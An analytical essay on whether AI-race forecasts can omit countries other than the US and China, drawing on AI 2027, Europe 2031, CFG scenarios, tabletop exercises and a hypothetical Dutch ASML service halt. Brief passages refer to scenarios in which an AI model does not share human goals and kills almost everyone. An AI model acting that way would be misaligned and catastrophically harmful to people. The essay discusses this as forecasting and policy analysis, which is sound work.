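A forecaster can leave a country out when no choice it could make would change the result being forecast. Continuing a current policy counts as a choice. For example, the Netherlands has refused since 2019 to let ASML sell EUV machines to China, and a forecaster who never mentions the Dutch still assumes they will keep refusing.

The change also has to last after other countries respond. If Taiwan stopped shipping chips but Washington persuaded it to resume within a week, the outcome would be the same as before. A country that can't change the outcome alone may be able to as part of a group, so the forecaster should repeat the test for any group that could plausibly act together.

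Unlikely choices are harder for a scenario writer to handle. Suppose ten countries each have a 5 percent chance of doing something that changes the result. In the most likely story, none of them does, so the writer can fairly leave all ten out. But if their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one acts is about 40 percent. The story shows only the most likely path, so leaving other countries out of it doesn't mean they don't matter.

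"Outcome" can mean who reaches AGI first, when it arrives, how safely the leader develops it, or how people share the power and benefits afterward. A country can affect one of these without affecting another. For example, if Taiwan's chip factories stopped, AGI would probably come later, but the United States might still get there first.

### The case for two players

The case for leaving other countries out is strongest on the question of who reaches AGI first. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe. The United States also has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, more than three times the planned cost of all seven European gigafactories.

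A country this far behind can catch up only by improving faster than the leaders, but AI that does AI research would help the leaders first. If the leader's algorithmic research speeds up fourfold, a follower's lag will grow from 12 months to 30 in half a year. CFR concludes that middle powers will never catch up if AI improves itself and still needs enormous resources.

The superpowers can also undo much of what other countries try. Washington can grant or refuse a license for a chip sale, cut off access to a model within hours, and offer some allies better terms than others. A forecaster who expects Washington to win most disputes can reasonably leave them out of the forecast.

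Limiting a scenario to the US and China also keeps it simple. If two governments each have three options, a forecaster has to consider nine combinations. With ten governments, there are 59,049. Nobody could write a scenario that covers them all, and a reader couldn't learn much from it.

Leicht gives the main reply in *The Awareness Gap*. He accepts that the United States and China hold most of the compute, talent and state capacity, but doubts that other advanced economies will accept the roles a two-power order gives them. He thinks their leaders underestimate how fast AI is moving, so they may realize it late and in a bad position. Some might then accept Chinese-built AI infrastructure on ruinous terms, as some countries did with China's Belt and Road construction loans. Others might try to slow AI down by restricting ASML's exports or by regulating AI so heavily that American companies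 earn less abroad and invest less, and a few might sabotage data centers.

These reactions are plausible, but most are slow because voters must first lose jobs, governments must fall into debt, and investors must notice lower foreign revenue. Regulation also does little to constrain a company that keeps its best model for its own research. Leicht's argument is therefore a good objection to a two-player forecast for 2032 but a weaker one to a forecast for 2027. It also concerns the race's timing and stability more than who finishes first.

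### Forecast dates and construction dates

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group shortened its forecasts slightly again in August.

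The November change was much larger. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its authors now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Few large projects outside the United States and China will be ready by then:

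| Project | Expected date | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, first 200 MW | Around the start of 2027 | 253,000 H100-equivalents |
| Humain's latest plan with Nvidia | Large deployments from mid-2027 | 84 MW, about 27,000 chips |
| Noetra's cluster in Japan | June 2028 | 275,000 H100-equivalents |
| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | Mid-2028 at the earliest | 2.02 million H100-equivalents |
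| Allied frontier laboratory, if it opened in January 2027 | First model in early 2029 | 7.5 million H100-equivalents after four years |
| EU gigafactories on sites without permits | Permits around mid-2030 | About 260,000 H100-equivalents each |

Only the first two rows fall before 2028. Together they total less than 400,000 H100-equivalents, or under 0.4 percent of the compute that the *AI 2027* supplement forecasts for the end of 2027. American projects are also larger. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* forecasts about 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the New Mexico site alone in the last quarter of 2028, two and a half times the total for the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

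The Emirates' later phases have no reliable date, because dispersing them across the country would require new designs, new grid connections and probably more time.

Under the November forecasts, the two-player case is right about new data centers, because a government that began building them in December 2026 would most likely finish after the events it hoped to influence.

But the same forecasts leave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will not beat top experts by the start of 2028, and every row of the table matters more in that case. Governments can also act without building anything new, by using existing memory factories, servers and service contracts for chipmaking machines. And the forecast for 2027 assumes no major deliberate slowdown, which other governments might help bring about.

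### Europe 2031

*Europe 2031* (June 2026), by Daan Juijn, Stan van Baarsen and colleagues, gives a third party the leading role. They modelled its format on *AI 2027* and tell the story through Caroline, a European Commission official, and her friend Christian, who runs a company in San Francisco. They say it isn't a prediction and that the exact dates are not the point. They wanted a consistent story that would frighten European leaders into acting.

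European leaders wrongly take DeepSeek's cheap model in early 2025 as proof that compute hardly matters, and OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 as proof of a bubble. By mid-2026, Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI compute and no strong claim to anyone else's.

In 2027 a freely downloadable model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos sets off a wave of ransomware attacks. Organizations that had switched to weaker European AI suffer most. The United States and China then ban open-source frontier models, and Europe becomes more dependent on American models. In 2028 Washington presses the Dutch to stop ASML from exporting older machines to China. The Dutch get little support from the rest of the EU, so they give in and ask for nothing in return.

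The next year the United States rations frontier AI by country. Most of Europe lands in the second tier, where American cloud companies halve its allocation. The EU considers trade retaliation but can't get a qualified majority. By 2030 American AI companies are buying failing European carmakers to turn their plants into robot factories, French debt is out of control, and Chinese lenders are supporting southern Europe.

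In March 2031 the White House demands that ASML become part of a Dutch-American holding company in which Washington has the controlling vote on production, customers and technology transfers. In return it offers capital and a share of America's AI dividends, perhaps €100 per European per year at first. If Europe refuses, it loses access to all American AI. Beijing replies that it will review exports of rare earths and robots if the Dutch sign, and sets an earlier deadline. At the talks in Washington, the German and Polish leaders favor the American deal, the Spanish leader prefers China, and the French president wants to refuse both. The main story ends before they decide.

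In the epilogue, set in June 2034, Caroline tells an AI interviewer that Europe could have reached 15 or even 20 percent of the world's compute in five years by cutting permit times from two years to three months and inviting American companies to build. She would have had a small group of middle powers bargain together instead of all 27 EU members. She also says she would have slowed AI down if she could, but Europe had no way to do so.

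The scenario's compute forecast puts the world total at about 370 gigawatts in 2031:

| | Share in the main story | Gigawatts, roughly | Share in the epilogue's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Just under 70% | 255 | About 60% |
| China | About 15% | 55 | About 13.5% |
| Other countries | About 11% | 41 | Slightly less |
| Europe | Slightly above 5% | 21 | 15% |

Measuring compute in gigawatts overstates China's share, because its chips do less computing per watt. China has about 11.5 percent of the world's AI compute today in gigawatts but about 5 percent in H100-equivalents. If that difference in efficiency lasts, China's 15 percent in 2031 would be about 7 percent of computing performance. Europe and the other countries together would have about 18 percent, more than twice as much as China.

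Tripling Europe's share would leave the world's total compute unchanged, because chip factories already run close to capacity wherever the chips end up. It therefore wouldn't change when AGI arrives, and it would hardly change who gets there first, since American companies would own much of the new capacity. Europe would gain a better claim to the benefits, because Juijn and colleagues think a government hesitates to cut off a continent that hosts a meaningful part of its compute. Most of the extra capacity would come online in 2030 or 2031, even if Europe had decided to build it in 2026.

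ASML is the more interesting test. In the story, the United States could not have kept extending its lead without the company's machines, and China would probably have caught up by then if it had been allowed to buy them. The Dutch refusal to sell to China therefore helped keep the United States ahead. Yet Europe never gets anything in return, and in the last chapter ASML is mainly a reason for others to threaten Europe. This is because the United States, with Taiwanese help, has stockpiled enough EUV machines and developed enough maintenance skill to manage without ASML for longer than Europe can manage without frontier AI. That is believable for 2031, after years of preparation, but would be much less so for 2027.

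Other writers also doubt that ASML's position will last. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, describes a scenario of European dependence in which even ASML starts to weaken.

Europe 2031 is partly a campaign, and its readers have treated it as one. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* describes a split between those who want Europe to speed up so that it can shape AI and those who fear it would lose safety and sovereignty by doing so. Europe 2031 argues that its cause would help everyone because a stronger Europe would make the transition safer. Its summary suggests that mediating between the United States and China might be a middle-power coalition's most important job.

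### What Europe can change in five other futures

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve quickly and in whether one actor or many control the leading systems.

| Scenario | What Europe does | What that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: AI hits technical limits | Invests while American money dries up, and one country's top company nearly matches the leaders | How widely people share the benefits; how safe open models are |
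| Big AI: a few American companies dominate | In one ending, trains a competitive open model; in the other, loses American services in a dispute over regulation | Whether customers have an alternative |
| Diplomacy: an accident leads to cooperation | Gives 35 percent of its gigafactories' compute to safety research and signs a licensing treaty | Mainly safety |
| Arms race: the superpowers militarize AI | In one ending, mediates after a nuclear standoff and helps to run inspections | Safety, timing and the balance of power |
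| Take-off: AI improves itself | Concentrates on adopting AI and leads work on biosecurity | Some kinds of misuse |

Plateau already looks dated, because in that scenario progress has flattened by late 2026. Europe has the most influence in Diplomacy and in the peaceful ending of Arms race, and the least in Take-off, the scenario closest to *AI 2027*. In Take-off, a Chinese company consults European officials before it openly releases a dangerous model, but they don't stop the release. Neither of that scenario's two endings depends on what Europe does afterward.

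None of the five forks begins with a European decision, even though CFG wrote the scenarios to help European policymakers prepare. Plateau splits on whether one enormous training run succeeds, Diplomacy on whether researchers learn to interpret their models' reasoning, and Take-off on whether the AIs share human goals. Big AI splits on how far an American order on open models reaches, and Arms race on whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it.

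Other countries come closest to changing the outcome in the peaceful ending of *Arms race*. After the standoff, the superpowers agree to pause some military AI but can't check on each other, so the EU and several neutral countries place inspectors in data centers and chip factories. The inspectors gain more authority with each new crisis. Eventually the EU successfully argues that it needs advanced AI of its own to understand what it is inspecting, and a third bloc emerges.

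*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) offers a theory of why this might happen. When great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, a technically able country that both find credible can mediate between them and certify what each is doing. The worse they are at checking on each other, the more they need such a country. This role is missing from *AI 2027*, where the two sides register their chips only with each other.

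The theory works better when both sides want a treaty than when neither will leave the race, because inspectors first have to be let into the building. CFG's inspectors get access only after a threat of nuclear war. Most American allies would also struggle to convince Beijing that they were neutral.

These scenarios are not independent evidence. Juijn helped write both CFG's scenario and Europe 2031. The compute forecast for Europe 2031 builds on the one for *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo commented on CFG's draft, and Leicht heavily shaped the plot of Europe 2031. If they all portray Europe as weak in a fast transition, that is partly because the people who worked on them talk to each other.

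### Why tabletop exercises don't settle it

In a written scenario, the same people decide what every government does, whereas a tabletop exercise assigns the roles to different people, who can surprise the designers. An exercise with separate teams for the United States, China, the Netherlands, South Korea and the Emirates would therefore be a useful test of the two-player view.

Few AI race games test the effect of adding other countries, and even fewer have published results. A typical game has teams for the American and Chinese governments and gives the remaining seats to companies. Some informal games add a Europe player but ask that player to act as Europe would be expected to, so they can't show what an unexpected European decision would do.

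RAND, the American research organization, has run far more games than most. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number in the hundreds and says they are for international partners, among others. In its two detailed published series, however, only an American team plays. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of another, Robot Insurgency. In both, players meet as senior national security officials and recommend a course to the president. They can discuss allies, but nobody can refuse an American request on an ally's behalf.

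European officials have also taken part in exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with help from Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated crisis that AI had made possible. This is a good way to find out whether a government knows whom to call and what powers it has. But the three cabinets met separately, so none had to respond to objections from the others or from the United States.

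The three reports cover 13 runs in total, each with a single national team. These runs provide evidence about how officials think in a crisis, but almost none about whether a third country can change the outcome of a race.

Even a game with ten national teams would need many repetitions. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that players' backgrounds, their state of mind on the day and the referees' judgment all affect a wargame, and that nobody can run enough games with human players to account for every variable. If each game has a 50 percent chance of ending well, a set of six games will have four or more good endings about a third of the time by luck alone. To show reliably that adding a Dutch team raised the rate of good endings from 50 to 70 percent, researchers would need about 90 games with that team and 90 without it.

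Players also tend to take more action than real governments do, because they want to take part in the game. A player can order a break with Washington without the risk to their career that a minister might face. A multi-country game would therefore probably exaggerate how often middle powers use their leverage.

A scenario or a game can expose a missing step in its designers' model. For example, if a team playing the Netherlands stopped servicing chipmaking machines and the referee had no idea what would happen next, the designers would have found a gap after a single run. Neither method can show how likely a real Dutch government would be to do this.

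### October 2027 with one more decision

The crisis in *AI 2027* is a good place to test whether adding other countries changes the outcome. A leaked memo casts doubt on OpenBrain's latest model, and a committee votes 6–4 on whether to keep using it.

Suppose that before that vote, the Dutch government requires a license to provide spare parts, software or engineers' visits for any EUV machine in Taiwan or South Korea, and issues none. It announces that service will resume when OpenBrain stops using the model.

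OpenBrain announced AGI in July, so a decision in October can't change two of the four results, who reached AGI first and when. It can still affect how soon superintelligence follows, how safely, and on whose terms.

The halt would barely affect chip supplies in the time available. If machines fail at a steady rate over a year without service, a twelfth of them are idle after one month, and the factories have lost about 4 percent of that month's output. Wafers already past the EUV steps would continue through production. Data centers would first see a shortage of finished chips in early 2028, and OpenBrain would keep every chip it already had.

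Any effect before then has to come through the committee. If its ten members vote independently and each is equally likely to go either way, the chance of six or more votes to slow down is 38 percent. That chance rises to 63 percent if the Dutch threat makes each member 10 percentage points more likely to vote that way, and falls to 17 percent if it makes each 10 points less likely. These figures are only illustrative because real committee members influence each other, but in such a close vote a small change in each member's leaning has a large effect on the outcome.

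The direction of the push is uncertain. A halt that affects only EUV machines helps the members who want to protect the American lead, because China has none to lose. They could argue that OpenBrain must finish before chips run short.

The Dutch could weaken that argument by also halting service on ASML's older machines in China, which Chinese factories use to make their best chips. Both superpowers would then face a shortage, though China's might be milder if its own engineers kept the machines going. The Dutch could also offer to help inspect both sides. China has just joined European leaders in calling for a pause, so it would find it awkward to reject the offer outright. This version seems more likely to win votes for slowing down than to lose them.

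| Result | If the committee still votes to continue | If the threat changes the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Who reaches AGI first | Already settled | Already settled |
| When | AGI already settled; superintelligence on schedule | Superintelligence comes some months later |
| How safely | AI kills almost everyone | People survive |
| How power and benefits are shared | No one is left to share them | An American-controlled world government, unless the Dutch bargained for something better |

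This would hurt the Dutch at once. Washington could cut off American AI services that European companies use every day, block parts that ASML buys in California, and question US commitments to NATO. TSMC would be furious, and Taiwan would have good reason to fear that a weakened chip industry would protect it less. A Dutch cabinet would have to accept all of this within days, based on a leaked memo, for perhaps a modest improvement in the odds of one vote, and most cabinets wouldn't. But a forecaster who leaves the Dutch out because they would probably do nothing has judged their courage without showing that their choices couldn't affect the outcome.

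Closing a hosted data center would achieve much less. If the Emirates switched off the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, and OpenBrain had been using all of it, the company would lose 1.3 to 1.7 percent of its compute. At the growth rate in the *AI 2027* supplement, OpenBrain would replace that compute in four or five days, while the Emirates would lose their standing in Washington.

The halt that the Dutch threaten would have a larger physical effect if it began earlier. Under the same assumption of steady failures, a halt starting in October 2026 would have halved the next year's EUV output and left the world's stock of AI compute up to a quarter smaller by the time of the vote. But in October 2026 neither the memo nor OpenBrain's worrying model existed, and no European government in the story had a reason to stop anything.
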